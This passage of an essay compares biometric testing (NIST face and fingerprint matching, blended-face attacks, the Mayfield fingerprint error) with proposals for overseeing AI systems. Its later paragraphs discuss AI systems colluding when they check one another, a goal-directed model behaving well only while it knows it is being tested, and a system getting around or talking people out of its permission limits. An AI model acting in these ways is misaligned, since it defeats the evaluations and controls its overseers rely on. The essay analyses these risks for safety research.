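Face and fingerprint matching provides the most direct evidence on the engineering argument. NIST can precisely measure a matcher's errors because the task has only two possible answers and the testers know which one is right. This supports the claim by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that specialized systems are easier to test. But the photographs blended from two faces show that a tester can accurately measure performance on the specified task and still miss an attack on the task's purpose.

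Some proposals would have AI systems check one another. Drexler discusses how to prevent such systems from colluding, but they can also make the same mistake without colluding, as fingerprint examiners did when they wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield. Dividing work among narrow systems therefore helps to catch mistakes only if some of those systems have different information.

British police forces preferred a biased face search to a more accurate one that gave them fewer potential suspects. If buyers of AI systems also prefer more results to more reliable ones, developers will have less commercial reason to keep their systems within strict limits.

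Biometrics has almost no bearing on Drexler's disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky. A face matcher makes mistakes, but it has no goal that favors naming one stranger over another, and it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Testers can therefore use its past errors to estimate its future ones, and a few thousand searches without a false positive set an upper limit on the likely error rate in similar searches.

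The same number of clean tests would set no such limit for a system that pursued its own aims and could recognize a test, because it might behave well only until the tests were over. Casper and Mindermann list tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested as a research priority. Limits on data, tools and permissions hold whatever the system is trying to do and however it behaves outside the tests, unless it finds a way around them or persuades somebody to remove them.
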